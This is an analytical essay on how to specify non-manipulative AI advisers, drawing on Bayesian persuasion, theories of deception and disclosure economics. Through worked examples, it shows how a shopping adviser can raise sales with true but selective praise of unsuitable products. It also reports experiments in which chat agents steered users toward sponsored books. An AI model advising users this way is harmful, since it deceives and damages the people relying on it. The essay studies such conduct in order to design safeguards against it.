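# Formal constraints for non-manipulative AI advisers: disclosure, informativeness and user welfare

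## How can an adviser steer a user without saying anything false?

People now ask AI systems what to buy and how to invest their savings. Such an adviser usually has more information than the user and passes on only part of it, since few users want to read it all. What it leaves out can change what the user does. For instance, if the company that runs the adviser earns a commission on sales, the adviser may mention only the facts that favour a purchase, and every sentence it writes can still be true.

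Economists' standard model of this kind of influence is Bayesian persuasion. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show that one person can change what another does, sometimes by a large amount, purely by choosing what information to provide. This holds even when the other person reasons perfectly and knows what the first is trying to achieve. The model involves no lying, in the sense of asserting what one believes to be false, so it is useful for studying the selection of information by itself.

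### The model

The *adviser* knows more about the situation than the *user* and chooses what to communicate. The user hears the message and acts. The economics papers call them sender and receiver. The *state* is the fact that matters for the user's decision but that they do not observe, such as whether a laptop will suit them. Before hearing anything, the user assigns a probability to each possible state. These probabilities are the *prior*, and the adviser starts from the same ones.

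A *signal* is the adviser's whole policy, which gives the probability of sending each message in each state. A single message, which everyday English would call a signal, is one draw from that policy. Two advisers can send the same message under different signals.

In Kamenica (2019), *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, the adviser first chooses a signal, and the user sees which one it chose. Chance then determines the state, and the signal produces a message, which the user reads before acting. *Commitment* means that the adviser fixes its policy before chance determines the state and cannot depart from it afterwards.

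Because the user knows the signal, they can reason backwards from message to state by Bayes' rule. Write $\mu_0(\omega)$ for the prior probability of state $\omega$, and $\pi(m\mid\omega)$ for the probability that the adviser sends message $m$ in that state. The user's *posterior*, their probability for the state after hearing $m$, is

$$\mu_m(\omega)=\frac{\pi(m\mid\omega)\,\mu_0(\omega)}{\sum_{\omega'}\pi(m\mid\omega')\,\mu_0(\omega')}.$$

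The user then takes whichever action has the highest expected payoff under the posterior. If two actions tie, by convention the user takes the one the adviser prefers. As Dughmi and Xu (2016) point out in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, a message has no meaning in this model beyond the posterior it produces. For example, if a shop labels every product "recommended", the label doesn't change the user's beliefs.

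The denominator in the formula is $P(m)$, the overall probability of message $m$. Multiplying through by it gives $P(m)\,\mu_m(\omega)=\pi(m\mid\omega)\,\mu_0(\omega)$. When we sum over all messages, the right-hand side becomes $\mu_0(\omega)$, because in any state the probabilities of the adviser's messages sum to one. So the posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors with this property Bayes plausible. An adviser therefore cannot make a Bayesian user more optimistic on average, because any message that raises the user's hopes must be offset by others that lower them.

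The adviser can produce any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives the signal that does so, $\pi(m\mid\omega)=\mu_m(\omega)P(m)/\mu_0(\omega)$. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the adviser can do equally well with at most one message per action, in effect a recommendation that the user is willing to follow. An adviser that wants to persuade can therefore find the best spread of posteriors first and then work out the messages that produce it.

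### A shopping adviser

The original example has a prosecutor, who wants convictions, and a judge, who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The same numbers apply to a shop where a product suits the user with probability 0.3. The user scores 1 for buying a suitable product or skipping an unsuitable one, and 0 otherwise. The adviser knows whether the product is suitable, and scores 1 if the user buys it, suitable or not, and 0 otherwise.

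A user who thinks the product suitable with probability $\mu$ expects $\mu$ from buying and $1-\mu$ from skipping. They buy once $\mu$ reaches 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 they are indifferent, and by the convention on ties they buy.)

If the adviser says nothing, the user still thinks the product has a 0.3 chance of being suitable and doesn't buy it. That choice is right whenever the product is unsuitable, so the user's expected payoff is 0.7, and the adviser sells nothing. If the adviser always discloses whether the product is suitable, the user always chooses correctly. Their expected payoff is then 1.0, and the chance of a sale is 0.3.

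The adviser can sell more than that by recommending every suitable product and three in seven of the unsuitable ones, and warning the user off the rest. The probability of a recommendation is then $0.3 + 0.7\times\tfrac{3}{7} = 0.6$. Half of that comes from suitable products, so the user's posterior after a recommendation is $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$, which is just enough for them to buy. After a warning it is 0. (The average posterior must equal the prior, and it does, since $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0=0.3$.) Sales are now 0.6, twice the figure under full disclosure. The user makes the right choice with probability $0.3+0.4=0.7$, buying a suitable product in 0.3 of cases and heeding a warning in 0.4.

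No other signal makes the user more likely to buy. The user buys only when their posterior is at least 0.5, so if they buy with probability $q$, those cases alone contribute at least $0.5q$ to the average posterior. That average is 0.3, so $q$ is at most 0.6.

| Adviser's signal | Chance of a sale | User's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0.7 |
| Full disclosure | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Sales-maximising | 0.6 | 0.7 |

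The user does exactly as well under the sales-maximising signal as under silence because they are indifferent between buying and skipping after a recommendation, and they skip after a warning. They could therefore skip every time and lose nothing. The adviser gives them real information, since its warnings are always right, but too little to make them better off. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same pattern for a firm that decides how much its customers can learn before they buy. The firm's best policy separates people who are sure the product is not for them from people just positive enough to buy it, and the firm captures the entire surplus. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a car salesman who tells some customers not to buy, which makes the others more willing to believe him.

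An adviser can steer a user without using the word "recommend", which might itself be considered false when applied to an unsuitable product. Suppose reviewers have praised the battery of every suitable product and of three in seven of the unsuitable ones. The adviser reports only this praise when a product has received it, and otherwise tells the user that the product will not suit them. Every statement is true, the user knows the pattern, and the probabilities are the same as in the sales-maximising signal.

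### When does the commitment assumption fit?

Commitment requires the adviser to keep to a policy fixed in advance and the user to know what that policy is. Deployed AI systems meet these two conditions to different degrees.

It is often reasonable to assume that an adviser keeps to a fixed policy. Kamenica gives the example of a school's grading policy. The assumption can hold even if the school knows each student's ability before it chooses the policy, as long as there are many students and employers know how grades relate to ability. A language model that answers many users with the same weights and instructions is in much the same position. For each kind of product and user, it recommends a purchase with some frequency, which is fixed before any particular user arrives, even if nobody has written it down. Dughmi and Xu mention another justification from the economics literature, which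 is that an adviser that expects to deal with people over a long period has to weigh a quick gain against its future credibility. This can have the same effect as a binding promise.

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, reject the assumption for language models, arguing that such advisers communicate after seeing the input and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders can verify. They prefer cheap talk, a model in which the sender faces no penalty for any message, cannot prove what it says and has made no prior commitment. The first point seems weaker, since a school also grades after seeing the exam and can still commit to a grading policy. The point about verification is harder to answer, because an operator can change the model or its instructions overnight, and users will often see neither.

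So the doubtful assumption is that the user knows the signal, and a shopping experiment gives some evidence against it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an eBook through either a search page or a chat agent using one of five frontier models. Unknown to the participants, a fifth of the catalogue was sponsored. On the search page, which ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. With a chat agent instructed to steer them towards sponsored books, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of that group reported noticing any bias. Because these agents were told to persuade, the experiment does not isolate the effect of truthful selection. When an agent only listed the sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions, 26.8% chose one, not significantly more than on the search page. Still, most people in the persuasion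 group were acting on advice without knowing the policy behind it.

That ignorance can greatly lower the user's payoff. A user who knows the signal can always ignore the message, so in the shopping example their average payoff never falls below 0.7. But if the user wrongly believes that the adviser speaks well only of suitable products, the adviser needs just one true and pleasant thing to say about each product. The user then buys every time, so sales rise to 1 and the user's payoff drops to 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion systematically harms people in the real world, limited rationality may be the reason.

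Several papers study substitutes for commitment. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) requires instead that messages be verifiable, so the adviser may be vague but can say only what is true of the actual state. If "suitable" and "unsuitable" are the only states, the adviser cannot sustain the sales-maximising signal under this rule. If a vague message led the user to buy, the adviser would send it for every unsuitable product, rather than for the three in seven that the signal calls for, and a user who expected this would not buy. The adviser can still prove that a suitable product is suitable, so sales are 0.3, as under full disclosure.

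Real products have more than one fact about them, though. In the battery example, this gives three kinds of product: suitable, unsuitable with a praised battery, and unsuitable without one. The adviser cannot claim praise that does not exist, and when the praise does exist, the adviser gains nothing by saying more. Under Titova and Zhang's conditions, sales of 0.6 are then an equilibrium outcome even without commitment. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, so selective disclosure is possible but not inevitable. More generally, they find that verifiable messages can replace commitment in a buy-or-skip choice once the set of states is rich enough.

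Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, suppose that outsiders can see how often the adviser sends each message, but not in which cases. They call a policy credible if the adviser cannot gain by reshuffling the cases while keeping the frequencies the same. Whenever the adviser's payoff does not depend on the state, every policy is credible. For example, if the shopping adviser makes recommendations 60% of the time, it sells 0.6 however it allocates them. Credibility gives the user little protection here, because the adviser also loses nothing by reshuffling. If all of those recommendations were for unsuitable products, sales would stay at 0.6 as long as users kept trusting the adviser, and the users' payoff would be 0.1.

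The adviser loses even that much credibility when it cares which products it sells. In Lin and Liu's example, a used-car seller, again with 30% good cars, would rather keep the good ones. The seller gains 2 from selling a bad car and only 1 from selling a good one, so it does better by passing bad cars and failing good ones. Buyers foresee this, so the seller cannot credibly tell them anything useful. An operator that earned double commission on unsuitable products would face the same incentives.

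*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) describes a method for open-ended dialogue in which the persuading model explains its own signal during the conversation. This addresses the user's ignorance only if the explanation is accurate, and the user can't confirm that from the conversation alone.

An adviser may need to commit in advance even to stay silent. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example with an attacker and a defender in which a well-informed AI leaves the defender worse off than no AI, because the attacker anticipates that the AI will tell the defender what it learns and adapts. If the AI could commit beforehand to an uninformative policy, this harm would disappear. Without that commitment, its silence is not credible, because it has an incentive to speak once it has seen the state.

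The model still gives an upper bound when the adviser cannot commit, because Kamenica and Gentzkow show that an adviser gains at least as much with full commitment as in any other communication game. So 0.6 is the most that any adviser can sell to the Bayesian shopper, as long as the shopper correctly understands how the adviser behaves. In *Information design*, Bergemann and Morris distinguish a literal reading of such models, with a real designer who can commit, from a metaphorical one, in which an analyst uses the design problem to find what could happen under many information structures. The metaphorical reading is often enough to judge how bad selective advice can get.

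### Four constraints and three tests

A rule against false statements does not prevent the adviser from using the sales-maximising signal, because the adviser can implement it with true sentences. A rule that prevents this has to constrain the signal itself, and there are four natural candidates. *Full disclosure* requires a signal from which the user can recover everything decision-relevant that the adviser knows. An *informativeness requirement* calls for a signal at least as informative as some benchmark, meaning that adding noise to the adviser's signal could reproduce the benchmark. A *user-optimal* rule requires the feasible signal that gives the user the highest expected payoff. A *welfare floor* sets a minimum for the user's expected payoff, such as the 0.7 that the shopper gets when the adviser says nothing.

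Any of these constraints has to be coherent, meaning that for a given decision it should be clear which signals comply, and the adviser should be able to use at least one of them. This depends heavily on how terms like "decision-relevant" and "payoff" are defined.

Someone other than the adviser must also be able to check that it meets the constraints. One conversation is not enough to show this, because the constraints apply to the adviser's whole policy. A shopper reads the same sentence about the battery whether the adviser says it only about suitable products or also about three in seven unsuitable ones.

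Finally, a constraint should allow selective communication. A useful answer is often two sentences long and leaves out nearly everything the adviser knows. Leaving things out can even improve the result, as in an example from Dughmi and Xu. An investor picks one of two stocks and looks only at short-term returns. Each stock is equally likely to be a dud, solid, or volatile. Volatile stocks pay the most in the short term, but only solid stocks pay anything in the long term. Suppose the adviser recommends the solid stock whenever there is exactly one, and otherwise recommends either stock at random. Following this advice is in the investor's interest even by their own short-term measure, and they get a solid stock five times in nine. Under full disclosure, they pick a volatile stock whenever there is one, and get a solid stock only three times in nine.

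## What exactly should a non-manipulation constraint rule out?

The shopping adviser that praises the batteries of unsuitable laptops tells no lies, yet most people would say it misleads its users. A rule against this must define what the adviser does wrong. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) distinguishes three things such a rule might target: lying, which depends only on what a message means; deception, which depends on what the listener comes to believe; and damage, which depends on what the listener then does.

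### Lying, deception and damage

Sobel assumes a shared language in which every set of states has a message meaning "the true state is in this set". A message is a *lie* in state $\theta$ if its accepted meaning excludes $\theta$. It is true if its meaning includes $\theta$, and the whole truth if its meaning picks out $\theta$ alone. So "Reviewers praise the battery" can be true, but not the whole truth, about a laptop that won't suit the user. These definitions don't depend on the user's beliefs or the adviser's aims.

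A lie doesn't have to mislead anyone. If sellers exaggerate and buyers fully discount the exaggeration, the claims are false but the buyers' beliefs come out right. Sobel also describes a case in which both sides gain from a lie. The speaker has strong but imperfect evidence, and the language only has words for certainty, so "it is A" tells the listener more than any true statement would. (A richer vocabulary, with phrases like "very probably A", removes the problem.)

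*Deception* compares the message that the adviser sends with others it could have sent. Write $\mu(\cdot\mid m)$ for the user's beliefs after message $m$. The message is deceptive in state $\theta$ if there is another message $n$, after which the user would give $\theta$ some positive probability, such that

$$\mu(\cdot\mid m)=p\,\mu(\cdot\mid n)+(1-p)\,\rho,\qquad 0\le p<1,\quad \rho(\theta)=0.$$

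Here $\rho$ is a set of beliefs that assigns zero probability to the truth, so the beliefs after $m$ are a mixture of the beliefs after $n$ and the completely wrong beliefs $\rho$.

Suppose the shopping adviser recommends an unsuitable laptop under its sales-maximising signal. The user's posterior is then 0.5, whereas a warning would have made them certain that the laptop was unsuitable. This posterior is an equal mixture of that certainty and the opposite one, so the definition applies with $p=0.5$. The calculation is the same if the recommendation consists of a true sentence about the battery, so deception doesn't require a lie. It doesn't require a gullible user either, since this user knows the adviser's policy and is right on average, but in this case the recommendation leaves them further from the truth than a warning would have.

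If the user would react to every message in the same way, no message is deceptive. But if the adviser can reveal the state and be believed, some message $n$ would make the user certain of the truth, and any message $m$ that leaves them less than certain satisfies the formula with $p=\mu(\theta\mid m)$. Sobel accepts this consequence and counts partial disclosure as deceptive whenever full disclosure is feasible. Banning deception in this sense would therefore require full disclosure, even of trivial facts. If the state includes which of two factories made the laptop, an adviser that leaves this out deceives the user even when it recommends the right laptop.

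*Damage* avoids this problem because it depends on the user's decision. A message is damaging in a given state if another available message would have led the user to an action with a higher payoff in that state. Leaving out the factory is not damaging if the user would have bought the same laptop anyway. Recommending an unsuitable laptop is damaging because the user scores 0 and would have scored 1 after a warning.

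Sobel judges damage state by state, so a policy can include damaging messages and still be good for the user overall. Suppose the shopping adviser recommended every suitable product and one in seven of the unsuitable ones. Its recommendations would be right three times in four, and the user's expected payoff would be 0.9, above the 0.7 they would get if the adviser said nothing. In one case in ten, though, the adviser would recommend an unsuitable product, and that message would be deceptive and damaging.

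### When must deception do damage?

Moving someone's beliefs away from the truth usually makes their decision worse, but not always. Suppose a user should skip a laptop if it has a weak battery or a poor screen, and this laptop's only fault is a weak battery. One message would leave the user thinking there is a 0.4 chance of a weak battery and a 0.6 chance of no fault, so they would buy it. A second message would leave them thinking there is a 0.2 chance of a weak battery, a 0.3 chance of no fault and a 0.5 chance of a poor screen, so they would skip it. The second message is deceptive by Sobel's definition (with $p=0.5$), but it leads to the right decision.

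Sobel rules out such cases in two ways. The first is to restrict the user's preferences. If each state has its own right action, and every other action is worth zero to the user, then for any deceptive message there is another that would have served the user at least as well. That message may be no better, because a small change in beliefs may leave the decision unchanged. The original shopper has such preferences, but the user with the faulty laptop doesn't, because skipping is right in two states.

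The alternative is to restrict the kind of deception. Sobel calls a message *strongly deceptive* if the better message would have moved the user's beliefs straight towards the truth:

$$\mu(\cdot\mid n)=p\,\mu(\cdot\mid m)+(1-p)\,I_\theta,\qquad 0\le p<1,$$

where $I_\theta$ is certainty that the state is $\theta$ and the two messages lead to different beliefs. Along this path only the true state gains weight relative to the others. If the user changes their action, they must therefore change to one that pays more in the true state. Strong deception is damaging whatever the user's preferences, as long as no action is optimal after both messages.

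That last condition excludes ties, and the sales-maximising signal produces one because skipping is optimal after both a recommendation and a warning. The recommendation still does damage because, by convention, the indifferent user buys. If the adviser recommended only two in seven of the unsuitable products, the user's posterior would be 0.6 and buying would be their only optimal response. Sobel's result would then apply without the convention.

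When there are only two states, every deceptive message is strongly deceptive, but few are when there are more, because three sets of beliefs rarely lie on one line. Real advice involves many states, so one generally can't infer that a message is damaging from the fact that it is deceptive, and has to consider the user's decision too. Sometimes the adviser's interests are enough to determine whether a message is damaging. Sobel shows that if the adviser and user have the same payoffs, no message sent in equilibrium is damaging.

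### Does manipulation require intent?

Sobel informally describes deception as a deliberate attempt to induce incorrect beliefs, but his formal definition doesn't mention the adviser's aims. If an adviser knows of a safety recall but a software bug removes it from the answer, the message can therefore count as both deceptive and damaging. Many people would call this a serious failure but not manipulation.

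A definition built for AI agents does include intent. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, take it from earlier work by Ward and others on structural causal games, which are diagrams of games with arrows showing which variables affect which. An adviser deceives a user about a proposition if three conditions hold:

- the adviser intentionally causes the user's decision;
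- the user believes the proposition, and it is false;
- the adviser does not believe it.

Belief and intention are both defined by behaviour here. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition was false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to switch to some other policy were that outcome guaranteed anyway.

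In Sahbane and colleagues' example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It defends or retreats, and a second agent, which wants to attack only a weak signaller, sees which it does. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). A weak signaller that retreats reveals that it is weak, is attacked and gets 1, so it defends and gets 2. The second agent holds back, as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, so by this definition it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller intends this, because it would retreat when weak if the second agent never attacked.

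The sales-maximising shopping adviser also meets all three conditions. After hearing about the battery, the user buys, as they would if they had seen for themselves that the laptop was suitable, so they count as believing it is suitable even though they give this a probability of only 0.5. The adviser says the same thing about any laptop with a praised battery, suitable or not, so it doesn't count as sharing the belief. If the user were certain to buy anyway, the adviser would lose nothing by disclosing everything.

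Sahbane and colleagues then tried two ways of training a signaller not to deceive. The first removed the signaller's influence on the other agent's decision during training. This produced honest behaviour in the game above, but the signaller learned nothing useful in a second game, where it could earn a reward only by informing the other agent. A rule against all influence would therefore rule out good advice along with bad. The second method checked each new policy for deception and kept the best one that passed. It found the best honest policy in both games, but these were toy games in which the check covered every possible situation, the other agent's policy was fixed, and training started from a policy known to be safe. Sahbane and colleagues warn that exhaustive checking may become intractable in larger problems.

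Some philosophers replace intent with benefit to the sender. Fallis and Lewis (2019), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, want a definition that covers fireflies, which mislead their prey without intending anything. They explain that the intent condition is there to exclude accidents, and that a benefit condition can also exclude them, because a sender that gains from misleading others is likely to keep doing it. This seems to fit trained models well. If training rewards sales and misleading messages increase sales, training will reinforce those messages whether or not the model has intentions.

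### What do legal definitions add?

Legal definitions tend to combine several of these elements. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's 1983 guidelines, as Sobel summarises them, a practice is deceptive only if it misleads, would mislead a consumer acting reasonably, and materially affects the consumer. Leaving information out can be enough to mislead. Sobel considers this definition closer to his definition of damage than to his definition of deception, because it requires an effect on the consumer.

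Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The system must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The word "purposefully" introduces intent, but the distortion itself need not be intended, because an "effect" is enough.

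This prohibition probably wouldn't cover the shopping adviser, because an unsuitable laptop is hardly a significant harm. It might cover an adviser that was equally selective about pensions or medicines. A high threshold makes sense for an outright ban, but a specification for a good adviser can be stricter.

### Is withholding information always manipulative?

Sobel's definition treats almost any withholding as deceptive when the adviser could have revealed everything. Martínez (2019), in *Deception as cooperation*, challenges the idea that one can identify manipulation from individual messages. He uses a game from the philosopher Brian Skyrms with three equally likely states and three actions. Each cell gives the adviser's payoff, then the user's.

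| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| State 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| State 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the adviser *pools* states 1 and 2, sending one message in both and a different message in state 3. After the pooled message, actions A and B are each worth 5 to the user on average, while C guarantees 8, so the user picks C. Skyrms classifies the pooled message as deceptive. In state 1, for example, it raises the probability of state 2 from 1/3 to 1/2, and the adviser gains from this at the user's expense.

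Martínez replies that a message makes sense only as part of a whole code, which sender and receiver build together and which serves both their interests. He shows that even a code halfway between the adviser's favourite and the user's favourite can contain messages that are deceptive by Skyrms's standard. The user has some power too, because if they only ever take actions A and B, the adviser's best response is to tell states 1 and 2 apart, which gives the user 10 every time. Martínez argues that either the user is manipulating the adviser in that equilibrium, or there is no manipulation in either equilibrium.

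The expected payoffs show how far the cooperation goes:

| Adviser's signal | Adviser's payoff | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Pooling states 1 and 2 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| Full disclosure | 4.7 | 10.0 |

Pooling is better than silence for both parties, but the user would do better still with full disclosure. Whether pooling counts as cooperative depends on which of these it is compared with. In the shopping example, by contrast, the sales-maximising signal leaves the user exactly as well off as silence would, and the adviser takes the whole gain. Both advisers withhold information, so withholding alone can't be what makes one of them manipulative.

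Before Martínez wrote, Fallis and Lewis had denied that the pooled message was deceptive. They compare it to a game in which a ball is under one of three cups. If you lift one cup and find nothing, the probability that the ball is under each remaining cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2. That includes the wrong cup, but you have still learned something. On their view, a message misleads only if it makes the user's beliefs less accurate than the prior, and the pooled message makes them more accurate. Recommending an unsuitable laptop does mislead by this standard, because it lowers the probability of the truth from 0.7 to 0.5. One message in Martínez's halfway code can also mislead, because it can lower the probability of the true state from 0.33 to 0.30. Their standard therefore permits simple pooling but does not entirely remove Martínez's difficulty.

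Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, also distinguish hiding the truth from deceiving. They hold that deception has the function of producing or maintaining a false representation, so merely preventing someone from acquiring a true one is not enough. Silence can still be deceptive on this view, for example when a user wrongly assumes that a laptop has a webcam and an adviser says nothing in order to maintain that belief.

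However, comparing the user's beliefs with the prior can make a misleading message look like an improvement. A commenter on Zack Davis's blog post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* (2020) imagines someone searching for an object that is equally likely to be north, east, south or west. Two thirds of witnesses want to help, and the rest point in the opposite direction. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The searcher's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, because they know that some witnesses are hostile. But their probability for south rises to 2/3, so they walk south. Judged only by the probability of the true state, the message improved the searcher's beliefs. Sobel's definition classifies it as deceptive, because "north" would have left the searcher with a probability of 2/3 for north.

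Davis replied to Martínez in *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* (2021). He accepts that people with different interests will be strategic about what they reveal, but he still distinguishes messages optimised to reflect the facts that matter for a decision from messages optimised to control the decision. His example is a health agency that advises the public against buying masks so that doctors don't run out. The advice is unobjectionable if judged only by how well the resulting actions serve the agency's goal. One commenter answered that the agency would lose credibility and so some influence over later decisions, a loss that a one-shot game leaves out. Davis's distinction captures what seems wrong with the shopping adviser, but it makes the constraint depend on purpose again, and one can't tell from a message what it was optimised for.

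### What follows for a specification?

A rule that applies to each message separately can prohibit lies, because anyone who knows the facts can check a sentence against them. But it can't prohibit selective praise without also prohibiting harmless praise, since the same sentence can be either.

Full disclosure and the informativeness requirement apply to the whole policy, so they can distinguish the two. They don't depend on whether the user gains or loses. In Skyrms's game, either requirement would forbid pooling states 1 and 2 if the benchmark signal separates them, even though pooling leaves the user better off than silence does.

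The user-optimal rule and the welfare floor apply to the user's expected payoff. A floor at the silence baseline would allow both pooling in Skyrms's game and the shopping adviser that recommends one in seven unsuitable products. In both cases the user is better off on average, but the adviser sometimes sends a message that is damaging in Sobel's sense. A floor is therefore too weak for someone who thinks no user should ever receive such a message, though it may be enough for someone who cares about how users fare overall.

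None of the four constraints refers to intent. This makes them easier to apply to a trained model, because nobody has to establish what the model would have done if the sale had been guaranteed. But an adviser that leaves out a recall because of a bug fails in the same way as one that leaves it out to sell more, so the constraints don't separate error from exploitation, which matters for blame and penalties. An adviser built to exploit its users would also pass whenever its interests coincided with theirs.

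## Is full disclosure a workable requirement?

Full disclosure would end the shopping adviser's selective praise, because the adviser would have to pass on everything it knows. Unlike a user-optimal rule or a welfare floor, it can also be specified without working out what users want or measuring their payoff. This is because full disclosure is best for a Bayesian user whatever their goals, as long as reading takes no time or effort.

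### Why don't the user's goals matter?

Let $u(a,\omega)$ be the user's payoff from action $a$ in state $\omega$. A user who knows the state can pick the best action for each state separately, so under full disclosure they expect

$$V_{\text{full}}=\sum_\omega \mu_0(\omega)\max_a u(a,\omega).$$

Under any other signal $\pi$, they must pick one action per message, and that action has to serve in every state in which the adviser might have sent the message:

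$$V_\pi=\sum_m P(m)\max_a\sum_\omega \mu_m(\omega)\,u(a,\omega).$$

The second figure can't exceed the first. After any given message, choosing an action separately for each state is at least as good as choosing one action for all of them, and since the posteriors average to the prior, the same is true of the totals. A fully informed user could also simulate a less informative adviser by drawing a message at random with the probabilities $\pi(m\mid\omega)$ and acting on it alone. That would give them exactly $V_\pi$, so full information can't make them worse off.

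Neither argument uses any property of $u$, so both apply equally to someone who wants the cheapest laptop and someone who wants the lightest. But they assume that nobody else reacts to what the user knows. In the earlier example of an attacker and a defender, a well-informed AI hurts the defender because the attacker adapts to it.

### Would the facts come out without a rule?

A well-known argument in economics suggests that a disclosure rule may be unnecessary, because sceptical buyers will force sellers to reveal everything anyway. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) illustrates it with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product, and credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. The salesman can report or conceal each piece but can't misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. His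 commission rises with the quantity he sells, and the buyer buys more when they expect higher quality.

Suppose a product's quality is a grade from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and the salesman can either prove the grade or say nothing. If buyers assumed that a silent salesman had an average product, a 3, then a salesman with a 4 or a 5 would do better by proving it. Once buyers realise this, they expect a silent salesman to have a 1, 2 or 3, for an average of 2, so a salesman with a 3 proves his grade as well. That leaves only 1s and 2s among the silent, and a salesman with a 2 can beat their average of 1.5 by proving his grade. Only a salesman with a 1 stays silent, so buyers can infer his grade too. Economists call this *unravelling*.

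Milgrom's proof is more general and doesn't go grade by grade. Write $\theta$ for quality, $x$ for the salesman's data and $r(x)$ for his report. He could always disclose all of $x$, so in equilibrium his report must lead the buyer to expect at least as much quality as the full data would:

$$E[\theta\mid r(x)]\ \ge\ E[\theta\mid x]\quad\text{for every } x.$$

Averaged over all possible data, though, both sides equal the quality that the buyer expected at the start, because a Bayesian's beliefs average to the prior. If the report flattered the product for some data, it would have to undersell it for other data, and the inequality doesn't allow that. So the two sides are equal, and the buyer always buys what they would have bought after seeing everything. (Milgrom sets aside equilibria in which the buyer resolves to ignore even precise reports, on the grounds that no sensible buyer would do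 so.)

The argument fails if the salesman can lie freely. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) covers the cases between Milgrom's model, where lying is impossible, and cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty. When lying is possible but penalized, senders almost always claim to be better than they are. Receivers allow for the exaggeration and can still identify the weaker senders, but they can't tell the strongest ones apart because those senders all make the same top claims. If the conflict of interest is large, the outcome ranges from full revelation when lying is impossible to no revelation when it carries no penalty. A sentence from a language model counts as verifiable in Milgrom's sense only if the user can check it, for instance by following a link to a test result.

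Unravelling also requires the buyer to know how much the salesman knows. Milgrom notes that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* drops this assumption and finds that unravelling then fails. Suppose a product suits the user with probability 0.7, and the adviser has a 50% chance of knowing whether it does. An adviser that knows the product is suitable proves it, and any other adviser says nothing. Silence then comes from an uninformed adviser with probability 0.5 and from one hiding bad news with probability 0.15. After silence, the user's posterior that the product is suitable is $0.35/0.65\approx0.54$, which is high enough for them to buy. An adviser with bad news can therefore keep quiet and make the sale. The user makes the right choice with probability 0.7, compared with 0.85 if the adviser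 always disclosed what it knew.

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) models a sender who gathers information in private and then chooses which verifiable results to show. The receiver doesn't know how many experiments the sender was able to run, so they can't tell whether any results are missing. Under general conditions, the sender does as well as it would with full commitment. This seriously weakens the case for relying on scepticism to protect users of AI advisers, since a user rarely knows what text a language model has processed.

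Milgrom's buyer also chooses how much to buy, so any improvement in expected quality brings the salesman a larger commission. When a shopper buys either one laptop or none, the adviser gains nothing by raising expected quality further once the shopper has decided to buy. This is why Titova and Zhang could find equilibria with selective disclosure.

### Do people treat silence as bad news?

Even where the other assumptions hold, unravelling depends on users drawing the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game. A sender chose whether to share private information with a receiver, who then acted. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete.

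The experimenters also asked participants about their beliefs. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly predicted how much they withheld. Receivers also acted in line with their own beliefs, but many were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen. So the senders who kept quiet were responding sensibly to a real mistake by receivers. In the five-grade example, if buyers kept reading silence as a 2, a salesman with a 1 would gain by staying silent, and buyers would overestimate his product every time.

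*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* attributes the mistake to receivers partly ignoring the link between what the sender knows and what the sender chooses to show. The experimental game had only one attribute to disclose or withhold. Noticing what is missing is probably harder outside the laboratory, because a product like a laptop has dozens of attributes and a user may not think of half of them.

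Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers got no repeated feedback, so people might learn to be more sceptical if they got it. But an adviser's users are badly placed to learn, because someone who buys an adequate laptop on its recommendation will usually never hear about the better one it left out. A disclosure rule would therefore protect users from omissions in a way that their own scepticism doesn't reliably do.

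### What does "everything" include?

Whether an adviser has disclosed everything depends on how one defines the state. One word fully discloses a laptop's state if the only possible states are "suitable" and "unsuitable", but it leaves out nearly everything if the state also includes the laptop's weight, failure rate and factory. An operator that could choose the definition could make the requirement meaningless, for example by including only the battery and screen and leaving out how often the laptop breaks.

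Milgrom avoids this by defining full disclosure relative to a decision. In his model, a salesman discloses fully if the buyer makes the same purchase they would have made with all the data. This definition is coherent and allows very short answers. Because the buyer's payoff is proportional to quality, they need only the expected quality, so a salesman with fifty test results could comply by truthfully reporting that one number.

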